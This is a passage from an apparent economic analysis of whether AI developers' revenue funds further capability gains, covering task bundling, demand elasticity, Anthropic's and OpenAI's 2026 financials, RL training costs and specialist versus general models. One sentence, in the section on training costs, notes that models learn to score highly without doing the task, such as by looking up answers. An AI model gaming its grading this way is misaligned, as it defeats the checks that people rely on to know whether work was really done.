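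Two of the example's assumptions make the threshold stricter than it often is. The first is that errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster, because a system that misreads the client's request will get several tasks wrong together. Clustering leaves more jobs free of errors at the same reliability per task. In the extreme case, where a job's tasks all succeed or all fail together, 90% reliability per task means that 90% of jobs come out right. The second assumption is that one mistake spoils the whole job. If the checker can see which task failed and have a person redo it for $10, the average cost at 90% reliability per task falls from $90 to $35. Work in which mistakes are easy to find, such as programming with automatic tests, can therefore become a market well before other work of the same difficulty.

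Economists call this kind of production an *O-ring* process, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer, and the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on it. If one step fails, the whole process fails, so making any step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. Autor adds that automating some steps raises the value of the people who do the rest. A bookkeeper who does the one task the software can't do may get a raise, paid out of savings the AI company had hoped to collect.

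Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. When a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. The machine then has to outperform a less hurried worker at the remaining tasks. As a result, automation happens in jumps even if the technology improves smoothly.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of tasks can also make the returns to capability come in lumps. Suppose a system can extract figures from invoices and write the monthly report, but can't do the step in between, resolving discrepancies. A person has to take over the extracted figures, resolve the discrepancies and hand the figures back. Once the system can do the middle step too, it can run all three without either handover. That last improvement is worth more than the wages for the middle step, while earlier improvements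 may have been worth less than the wages for the steps they automated. In this theory, the returns arrive only once AI quality passes a threshold that makes longer chains worthwhile.

Each additional point of coverage adds a different amount of market value. A developer may pay for several points that add almost no sales before reaching one that opens the market for a whole occupation. Sales revenue may not fund the work in between, in which case the feedback loop would stop unless investors were willing to wait.

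### Weak links and the pull toward breadth

The same problem arises in whole industries. The economist Charles Jones has written about *weak links*, the poorly performing steps that limit what everything around them can produce. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does five of those hours' work instantly and for free. A worker can now finish twice as many jobs. Further progress on the automated half adds nothing, because the other five hours remain. In general, if AI speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *x*, output per worker rises by a factor of

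1 / (1 − s + s/x)

However large *x* becomes, this cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). If half of the work is automated, the limit is 2, and if 90% is automated, the limit is 10. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are often last because they are the hardest to automate.

Economic models of AI usually make some allowance for this. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how AI automation affects the economy, assumes that automated and non-automated tasks depend on each other, which dampens growth. It represents the relation between human and AI labour with a single number that stays constant over time, although according to its documentation the real relation is probably much richer and will change. A forecast from such a model can show that weak links matter, but it may not be a good guide to when any particular one will stop limiting growth.

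Weak links limit the market, but they also give developers a reason to broaden their systems. If one task blocks the sale of nine others, automating it is worth far more than the wages for that task, and doing so may require a different ability. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a version of this in a theoretical model where using machines for a task produces data that improves them. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, investment favors the tasks with little data, and automation eventually reaches all of them. When tasks can easily replace one another, data-rich tasks may instead attract investment, which produces more data and attracts more investment, and automation may stay confined to a few very productive tasks.

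Tasks within an occupation mostly depend on one another, since a bookkeeper who reconciles twice as many accounts still has to file the taxes. Tasks in different occupations often depend on each other less, so an AI developer can earn a great deal from programming without selling any bookkeeping. Bundling therefore favours systems that can do all the tasks in an occupation, without necessarily favouring systems that cover every occupation.

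### Testing AI on paid work

Most AI benchmarks use exam questions or puzzles, which nobody pays to have solved. Two tests from 2025 come closer to measuring the addressable market. OpenAI's *GDPval* uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals then compare the model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The score is how often the model wins or ties.

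The *Remote Labor Index*, from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as design, architecture and video. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The score is the percentage of projects judged acceptable.

A GDPval score is closer to the per-task reliability in the ten-task example, while a Remote Labor Index score is closer to the success rate for the whole job. A system could match experts on 90% of separate tasks and still complete only a minority of projects that combine them, so a rise in its GDPval score is weak evidence that a market has opened. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the tests cover different kinds of work and a GDPval output that loses to an expert's may still be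 usable.

Neither test captures everything an employer pays for. GDPval gives the model its instructions and materials at the start, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants and which files are out of date. Freelance projects are unusually self-contained, which is partly why companies can hand them to strangers. Both tests end when the work is delivered, before the client changes the brief or someone has to answer for a mistake.

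### Why wages overstate revenue

Even a system that can do the whole job will rarely earn its seller the full wage, because competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model.

Suppose work that cost $100 now sells for $5. The seller needs twenty times as many sales to earn what people used to earn from it. If customers buy only three times as much, a market worth $100 shrinks to $15.

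The effect of a price cut on revenue depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which unit sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity *e* stays constant, a twentyfold fall in price multiplies unit sales by 20<sup>e</sup> and revenue by 20<sup>e − 1</sup>. Suppose revenue starts at $100. With an elasticity of 0.5, unit sales grow to about 4.5 times their original level and revenue falls to $22. With an elasticity of 1, revenue stays at $100. With an elasticity of 1.5, unit sales grow to about 89 times their original level and revenue rises to $447.

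Elasticity varies widely between kinds of work. A household needs one tax return a year however cheap it is. Demand for software is probably much more elastic, because companies want many programs that they can't justify at present prices. Wages can even understate the market in such cases, because they leave out work that is too expensive to have people do today. For example, a company that now reviews a sample of its customers' calls might pay to have every call reviewed.

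If AI sellers took over all $30 trillion of work at 5% of its present cost, and the amount of work stayed the same, they would earn $1.5 trillion a year in total, about what Bajarin says businesses already spend on software. The 5% is an invented figure, but the example shows how price alone can remove the difference between the two ways of counting.

The price would also keep falling. Altman says the cost of using a fixed level of AI falls tenfold a year. If the price of a finished job fell at the same rate, the $5 job would sell for 50 cents after one year and 5 cents after two.

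Actual prices should fall more slowly than that. Altman's figure covers only the use of the model, while a $5 job may also include connecting it to a company's records and checking its answers. Customers also keep moving to harder work that uses more computing power. And a developer with the best model can charge extra as long as rivals can't match it. According to Fried, investors in Anthropic are betting that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve. Brunicki sees a threat from companies that adopt industry-specific models built on cheap open ones.

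Falling prices give developers a strong reason to keep improving their systems, because last year's abilities soon earn very little. They have much less influence on the direction of improvement. When bookkeeping becomes cheap, a developer can either add payroll or take on harder accounting problems that rivals still get wrong.

### How quickly customers can change

Customers usually have to reorganise a good deal before they pay for an AI system, even one that can do a job at an attractive price. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy only gradually, because people, organisations and institutions change slowly however fast the technology improves. They also warn that benchmark scores are a poor guide to a system's usefulness in real work. If they are right, the market that wage-based estimates measure may take decades to appear, and more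 capable models do little to bring it forward.

In the bookkeeping example, the employer has to give the system access to bank records, decide who approves payments, find out which mistakes it makes and agree on who is liable for them. Some staff have to change jobs or leave. Each step takes time even if the system is excellent.

However, more capable agents reduce the work of adoption. Programmers had to connect an early chatbot to a company's accounting software. An agent that can operate the same screens as an employee needs much less of this integration work, and a still better one could read the company's manuals, clean up its old records and write the instructions for its own use. On this view, adoption was slow because AI was not good enough, and it will speed up as AI improves. A general agent is also easier to adopt because a company that has approved it for one department can try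 it in the next without another purchase.

The reply works best for technical and clerical obstacles. A better agent can move the records, but it cannot make a bank accept its signature, and an insurer may want several years of results before covering its errors. Laws may also restrict the sale of highly capable models. Competition can overcome some of the remaining resistance, since a new company with no staff to retrain can organise itself around AI from the start and undercut older companies. That takes years in industries where customers seldom switch suppliers.

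Spending by large companies is so far consistent with either view. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, according to Fried, and in the third quarter of 2026 those customers' payments to Anthropic were less than 0.1% of their total expenses. Bajarin takes figures like these as a sign that the market is at a very early stage. They could equally mean that big companies find it easy to start using AI but hard to hand over much of their work to it. The need for organisational change has not prevented fast growth from a small base, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times the figure a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

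Slow adoption weakens the feedback loop more when prices are falling. Suppose a new ability opens up work worth $10 billion a year at today's AI prices, the price halves every year, and the amount of work stays the same. If all customers adopted the system at once, developers would take in $19.4 billion over five years. If a fifth of customers adopted it each year instead, developers would take in $7.1 billion, because most customers would arrive after the price had fallen. That would leave developers with about a third as much revenue to spend on the next system.

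## What general-model companies earn and how they reinvest it

Companies that sell general models have grown their revenue very quickly despite falling prices and slow adoption. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before it could sell shares to the public.

### Revenue since 2023

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025. *Anthropic S-1*, an analysis that ChatGPT wrote and Hetzscholdt (2026) published, gives $386 million for 2024. By these figures, revenue grew more than ninefold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025. Anthropic took in more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

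OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Its revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Second-quarter revenue was 18% higher than first-quarter revenue, which implies about $5.7 billion for the first quarter.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both together |
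|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion (+144%) | $6.7 billion (+18%) | $18.3 billion (+75%) |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion (+47%) | $10.0 billion (+49%) | $27.0 billion (+48%) |

Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the real gap between them is smaller than it appears in the table. The growth rates are easier to compare. Anthropic's growth rate fell by two-thirds in the third quarter, but the two companies' combined rate fell by only about a third because OpenAI's growth sped up. So Anthropic may have slowed partly because customers chose another seller, rather than because the market for general models weakened.

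Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and could pay for model development even if nobody bought access to Gemini. Google's spending is therefore weak evidence for a feedback loop driven by model sales. By contrast, Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models that Paper Instruments built on, has little revenue. In its prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, it reported revenue of 191 million yuan (about $27 million) for the first half of 2025 and research spending about eight times as large, so it was relying on investors rather than customers to pay for its next models.

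Anthropic wrote its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $63 billion in all. It therefore had a strong incentive to emphasise flattering measures, such as an "adjusted" profit that leaves out employees' share-based pay. But a company that misstates its revenue in a prospectus risks lawsuits and penalties, so the sales figures deserve more trust than the description of the opportunity. The third-quarter figures are unaudited. OpenAI's quarterly figures are less certain still, because they come from unnamed people and from documents that journalists saw.

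### Whether revenue follows capability

*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models at most six months old. Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, infers that new models set off growth. This fits the argument that each improvement opens a larger market, but it also fits a more ordinary explanation.

Suppose a software company pays Anthropic $1 million a month to have Claude fix bugs. When a better model comes out, the company switches to it by changing one setting. It still pays $1 million a month for bug fixes, but the whole bill now counts as revenue from a new model. If every customer did this, 100% of revenue could come from new models while the market stayed the same size.

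Customers switching from older models can't account for all of the new models' revenue. If the 80% share held throughout the third quarter, new models brought in at least $13.6 billion. Anthropic's total revenue two quarters earlier was $4.7 billion, so even if customers had moved all of that spending to the new models, at least $8.9 billion would be additional spending. The software company may have given Claude more bugs to fix, or larger ones, or it may have started using Claude for contracts and invoices. Only the contracts and invoices would be new kinds of work, and the age of the models doesn't show which happened.

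A company's revenue seems to depend as much on how its models compare with rivals' as on how good they are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to a period when the practical quality of its models slipped relative to those of OpenAI and others. OpenAI's revenue recovered in the same months after it released new models. But OpenAI also made price cuts that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes as aggressive, so better models may not explain the whole recovery.

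Price cuts had a smaller effect on Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the second quarter's 144%.

A developer whose models lose most of their buyers after six months has to keep spending on new models just to maintain its sales, and only spending beyond that pays for growth. But it keeps its customers, its data and much of its research from one model to the next, and a successor often costs it less than it would cost a newcomer.

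### How much of the growth comes from breadth

Most of Anthropic's growth seems to have come from customers it already had. It reported *net revenue retention* of about 900%, according to Rijo, so customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. At that rate, the $1.4 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 would have grown to $12.4 billion, nearly three-quarters of revenue a year later. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may calculate retention over a different period.

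A customer can spend nine times as much on Claude by using it in nine departments instead of one, or by giving it longer jobs in a single department. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). An agent that works on a program for an hour uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question about it. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes says that customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, and that each task uses more tokens. This growth comes from autonomy and capability level, and requires no new kind of work.

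Programming is the obvious candidate for such growth, and several measures show how large it is:

- When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it put yearly revenue from Claude Code, its programming agent, at over $2.5 billion at the current rate. Its total was $14 billion, so Claude Code made up about 18%.
- In September 2025 Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts samples of Claude use by the kind of work, put computer and mathematical tasks at 36% of conversations in the Claude app. They made up 44% of use through the *API*, the connection that lets other companies' software call the model.
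- OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, found that programming grew from about 11% of the tokens it handled in early 2025 to more than half by late that year.

All three measures need correction. The Claude Code share understates coding because it leaves out companies that build their own programming tools on Claude and pay through the API. OpenRouter's share is probably too high for the whole market. Its users are mostly developers, and programming requests tend to be long because they include existing code, so they take up a larger share of tokens than of requests. The Economic Index counts conversations instead of dollars. Coding probably brought in at least a large minority of Anthropic's revenue, and quite possibly most of it.

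There are also signs that use is spreading to more kinds of work. In the Economic Index, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026, partly because coding, the app's largest use, was moving to tools that use the API. Lorica reads the prospectus as showing broader adoption among businesses, with customers going beyond the API to Anthropic's own products. But a customer that switches from the API to Claude Code may still be using it for the same kind of work.

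Customer numbers don't settle this either. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later. Fried reports that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $1.7 billion each on average. Azhar does not consider customer concentration a major issue. But all 11,900 customers could be buying Anthropic's models for programming, which would make demand deep rather than broad in Bresnahan and Gambardella's terms.

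Anthropic said that 5% to 7% of its revenue over those nine months came from customers who broke its rules, and this part probably doesn't reflect demand for ordinary office work. Some experts whom Fried cites suspect that much of it comes from *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Rivals who do this help fund Anthropic's next model while building a cheaper competitor to it.

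### Anthropic's range and OpenAI's

OpenAI sells to a wider public than Anthropic. It has more than 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Rolfes estimates that Anthropic earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses. People also use the products differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study of consumer accounts, found that only 4.2% of messages concerned programming. Most asked for practical advice, information or help with writing.

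OpenAI earned more than Anthropic in 2025, but Anthropic overtook it in the second quarter of 2026 with fewer kinds of customer, which suggests that breadth of use isn't what brings in money. OpenAI then partly caught up by selling more of the business products that Anthropic sells. Its business sales doubled in the third quarter, 凤凰网 reports. If they made up half of that quarter's $10 billion in revenue, they rose from $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase in total revenue, while consumer revenue grew by only about a fifth.

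This is good evidence that a deep market can be worth more than a broad one, at least for now. It is weaker evidence against general models, because Claude is a general model that can also discuss law or write poetry. Anthropic's customers largely want software, but its programming agent may depend on that wider ability to understand what they are asking for. The comparison shows which uses people pay for most, but it doesn't show whether a model trained only on code could have earned as much.

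### How much goes back into development

By mid-2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Other figures for its cash range from $122 billion to $134 billion, depending on what they include. Most of the money came from three recent rounds. Sacra, a research firm, lists $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026, and Tully adds $65 billion in May. Anthropic's IPO in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

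Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money. Over the same years it took in about $21 billion from customers, which covered roughly two-thirds of its spending. In the first half of 2026 its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to Tully, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. Sales could pay for the company's growth at that point, so the link from sales to investment was working at least in that sense.

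OpenAI depends much more on investors. In 2025 it spent $34 billion, about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Dina reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so it still spent about $2.10 for every dollar of revenue. Its loss is growing even though its spending has fallen relative to revenue. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI recently completed the first $11 billion of a funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion. That $11 billion would cover about three months of losses at the present rate.

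General-model companies spend some of their computing money on training better models and some on serving customers of existing ones. Lorica reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing, including both training and serving, rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Computing cost $5.6 billion that quarter, or 48% of revenue.

This puts a rough limit on reinvestment. In the loop-gain examples, a developer puts half or more of its revenue into development. Anthropic's spending on computing could have met about that half only if none of it had gone to serving customers. If training took half of its computing, Anthropic reinvested about 24% of revenue through computing, plus its researchers' pay. With 24% instead of 50%, the gain for a point of coverage that costs $3 billion and earns $9 billion falls from 1.5 to 0.72. Sales alone would not then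 keep the loop growing, even though the company was making an operating profit.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and about $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research computing went to experiments and other preparatory work, not to the final training of released models. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $3.7 billion, less than it spent on research computing. A company can do this only while investors cover the difference. As sales grow, serving customers takes up more computing, and the share left for development may fall even as the total rises.

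### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has raised or earned. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, Fried quoted $637 billion, and Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The October filing described individual contracts but left the total blank, as Rijo notes, so these readers had to add up the contracts themselves and probably included different ones. A week later, Anthropic reported a total of about $895.4 billion, including commitments signed after 30 September. Nearly all of it was for computing and infrastructure.

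The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). However, either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their deal, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice. Of the contracts Tully counted, 70% by value were non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay about $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

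The total equals more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the payments run until 2045. MarketWatch gives the schedule:

| Payments due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| By September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, slightly less than the computing payments due in the next 12 months. To keep computing at 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, Anthropic would need revenue of about $145 billion in those 12 months and about $240 billion a year after that, which is about three and a half times the third-quarter rate.

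PitchBook (2026) calculated that investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in the year were expecting its revenue to reach $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The Straits Times reported that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November share sale.

Anthropic's spending is also more firmly committed than its revenue. Many customers, as Fried points out, pay only for what they use, while Anthropic has promised years of minimum payments. Rolfes calls the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Customers can move to a cheaper model within days, and Anthropic would still be committed to its data centres if they did.

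### What slower growth would do

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the next year's revenue would be about $82 billion if that slowdown continued, and about $193 billion at the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same range for the next four quarters, from $82 billion if the growth rate keeps falling by two-thirds each quarter (to 15%, then 5% and so on) to $194 billion if it stays at 47%.

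The company's history gives some support to the higher figure. The published totals imply that revenue grew by about 48% in the last quarter of 2025, 132% and 144% in the next two quarters, and 47% in the third quarter of 2026. That last figure could be a return to the earlier pace after two exceptional quarters. But adding 47% to $17 billion is much harder than adding 48% to $1.4 billion, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it does not expect comparable growth to continue.

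If Anthropic's revenue were $194 billion, the roughly $70 billion in payments due by September 2027 would take 36% of it, and sales could fund a great deal of further development. If revenue were $82 billion, the payments would take 85%. Anthropic's other costs, such as salaries, were about $5 billion in the second quarter, or $20 billion a year. Together with the payments, they would come to about $90 billion, or $8 billion more than the lower revenue figure.

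If Anthropic's revenue levelled off at $84 billion a year, its other costs stayed at $20 billion, and it signed no new contracts, its shortfall through the end of 2030 would be about $180 billion. It had $146.6 billion available in September, including a credit line, according to Nolan, and it raised $81.3 billion in November. It could therefore meet the scheduled payments until 2031, although the payments outside the stated total could use up the remaining money.

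Investment would not fall as soon as sales stopped growing, because Anthropic's contracts would keep delivering computers, and it could use those not needed for customers to train models. For a few years, slower sales might even leave it with more computing for research. The damage would come later, when the company had to raise money again from investors who had expected several times as much revenue. A fast rise in spending is therefore poor evidence that the loop gain is above 1, since contracts based on last year's expectations can keep spending high long after sales disappoint.

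Anthropic's third quarter already shows how growth can cost more than it brings in. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter, but operating costs rose by $6.9 billion, turning a $974 million profit into a $567 million loss. The costs included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than computing booked years ahead. Long-term contracts should help, but only if Anthropic sells enough to use the computing it books.

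### The market loop and the technical loop

AI progress can lead to further progress in at least two ways. In the *market loop*, the subject of the economic argument, a better system brings in money that pays for a still better one. In the *technical loop*, a better system speeds up AI research directly, by writing code, running experiments or proposing ideas, which helps produce its successor. The technical loop could run inside a company with no customers, as long as someone paid for the computers.

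Anthropic treats AI that improves AI as a serious prospect. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as making this, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. According to Rijo, the company added in November that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that threshold would trigger additional requirements under its safety policy.

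The two loops can strengthen each other. Sales pay for the computers that human and AI researchers need for their experiments. Faster research lowers the cost of the next improvement, which is the denominator of the loop-gain formula. If AI cut the cost of a point of coverage by two-thirds, the gain would triple even with no new customers.

The market loop and the technical loop can also favor different investments. A company that follows the market would teach its system bookkeeping as soon as that became the most profitable use of its researchers' time. A company that relies on the technical loop would first improve programming and experiment design, even if bookkeeping would sell better. Its system might stay narrow for years and then become general quickly, once automated research made new skills easy to add. If automated research never made them that easy to add, the system would be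 very good at programming but remain narrow.

The loops are hard to separate in company accounts because programming is both what customers seem to buy most and what AI researchers need most. A lab that spends heavily on coding may be following its sales, speeding up its own research, or both. Heavy spending on skills that many customers want but AI researchers have little use for, such as payroll or insurance claims, would be a clearer sign of the market loop.

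## Whether AI investment buys breadth or depth

Company accounts show how much companies spend on developing general models, but not whether that spending makes the models more general. That depends on which costs a developer pays once for all uses and which it pays again for each new kind of work.

### Shared and separate training costs

In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. It learns some chemistry, contract law and bookkeeping in the same run, so supporting one more use adds little to the cost of training. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term "foundation model", predicted that hospitals would benefit because they could adapt one model to search patient records, answer patients' questions and help control surgical robots.

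Reinforcement learning, the graded practice that Mechanize sells environments for, comes later and is more specific. For programming, a lab might supply a program with a bug and automatic tests that pass once the model has fixed it. For office work, the lab might supply a copy of Excel, ask for a table of revenue by region, and have a grading program compare the result with a correct one. The lab has to build each of these exercises separately.

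Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered prices from 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them. A training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Mechanize estimates that a lab also spends about $2,400 on computing for each task.

If a developer bought 5,000 bookkeeping tasks at $1,000 each and ten detailed copies of accounting programs at $300,000 each, it would spend $8 million. Adding $12 million for computing would bring the total to $20 million. A hundred such domains would cost $2 billion, about a tenth of the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026. The number of tasks is invented, and reliable bookkeeping may take many more. But at these prices, most of a general model's cost is shared across domains,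 as economies of scope require.

The separate costs rise steeply where results are hard to grade. Automatic tests can check a bug fix in seconds, whereas the quality of a hiring decision may not be clear for a year. Models also learn to get high scores without doing the task, for example by looking up the answer, so graders need many rounds of correction. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could find experts easily enough, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Extra money therefore buys breadth most cheaply in computer-based work that a program can grade.

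Labs have so far spent cautiously on RL environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected the labs' total to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing VC is an investor and its estimate is rough, but the gap between the two figures is a reason not to treat the $1 billion as money spent.

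Labs started with mathematics and programming, and office work such as expense reports and customer databases is now a major area of growth. One founder attributed this to labs caring about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". If so, labs would add new kinds of work in order of revenue and ease of grading.

### How far skills transfer

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in one domain improves performance in others, using about 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other domains, but made large gains in logic, simulation and tables only when trained on those. Mathematics, programming and science are common in pretraining text, unlike the other three, so reinforcement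 learning seems to draw out abilities that models had already acquired in pretraining.

The training method matters too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning and found that in most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other domains. In a controlled comparison on one 14-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved its performance in other domains, while training it to imitate worked solutions often weakened its other skills.

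Both experiments used much smaller models than the leading labs sell, and mostly short problems rather than tasks that take hours. Still, the suppliers had similar impressions. One told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well as others, and another thought that demand for them might be shrinking. Labs would also have little reason to buy tasks such as filing expense reports if training on mathematics made models better at everything.

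Reinforcement learning also requires a model that sometimes succeeds at the task, because it has no success to reinforce if every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Pretraining therefore limits which specialities a developer can add cheaply. Pretraining data probably includes a lot about accounting principles and very little about how clerks at a particular company settle a disputed invoice, so transfer may help with the textbook parts of bookkeeping, while the rest may need separate training.

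### The case for building specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that developers should stop aiming for breadth. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. A system that spreads finite resources over more tasks also has less for each. In addition, tasks can compete for space in a model or pull its training in opposite directions, so that learning one makes the model worse at another, which is called *negative transfer*. Their main example of successful focus is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and owes its accuracy to data and a design chosen for that one problem.

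The theorem has little bearing on paid work, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern. Bookkeeping, payroll and contract review all use language, arithmetic and common sense, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. The argument from finite resources depends on each task needing its own share of them, which is untrue of pretraining. AlphaFold is a good example of the value of specialization in protein folding, where the data look nothing like ordinary documents, but a weaker example for office work.

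They also note that many large models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, and they count this as specialisation, but to a buyer or an investor such a model is still one general product. Their research goal is a system that learns new tasks quickly, and they expect it to need broad knowledge from unlabelled data. They therefore disagree with general-model developers less than the paper's title suggests, and mostly about what to build on top of the shared base.

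*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that once millions of people use a model, answering them takes more energy than training it did, and that models that reason at length before answering use far more energy per question. To reduce running costs, the paper proposes small models, each expert in one domain, and a light general model that splits up a request and sends the parts to the right experts. A question about a new drug might go to one model for biochemistry and another for law. Only the experts needed would run, and some could run on a phone.

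In their view, current models reason deeply only in mathematics and programming, because those fields already have formal rules. Other fields would first need explicit structures, such as a map of how diseases, symptoms and drugs relate, from which a developer could generate reliable practice problems. But someone has to build a separate structure for each field, so the plan has the same domain-by-domain costs as reinforcement learning. It also adds handovers between models, where one misunderstanding can spoil the whole job.

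People who sell AI services make a simpler version of the argument. Babak Hodjat of the consulting company Cognizant told Edwards in *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (2025) that a model is good enough once it can follow instructions in a limited domain, use tools and communicate with other agents. Beyond that threshold, a larger model costs more without doing the job better.

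### Who benefits from the shared cost

The usual reply is that specialist companies would each have to pay for their own base. Suppose a general base costs $5 billion and training for each of 20 professions costs $20 million. One company that serves all 20 would spend $5.4 billion. If 20 specialists each built a smaller base for $500 million and spent the same $20 million on training, they would spend $10.4 billion in total, nearly twice as much.

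The reply fails if the specialists can start from an open general model, as Paper Instruments did. Each then spends only its own $20 million. The economies of scope are just as large, but the company that paid for the base doesn't benefit from them. A general-model developer keeps its advantage only while its private base is much better than the open ones.

A specialist model can also recover its training costs by being cheaper to run. On Paper Instruments' own test, its model cost $1.13 less per task than GPT-6 Sol. A company that saved that much on every task would recover $20 million after about 18 million tasks. A large bank could process that many invoices, but most odd jobs in an office could never reach that volume.

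### General and specialised systems on the same questions

In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, the best-known early specialist model, on data that was about half financial text. GPT-4, which OpenAI had built for no particular industry, soon matched or beat it on several financial tests. More recent comparisons of specialist and general models are less one-sided, especially in medicine.

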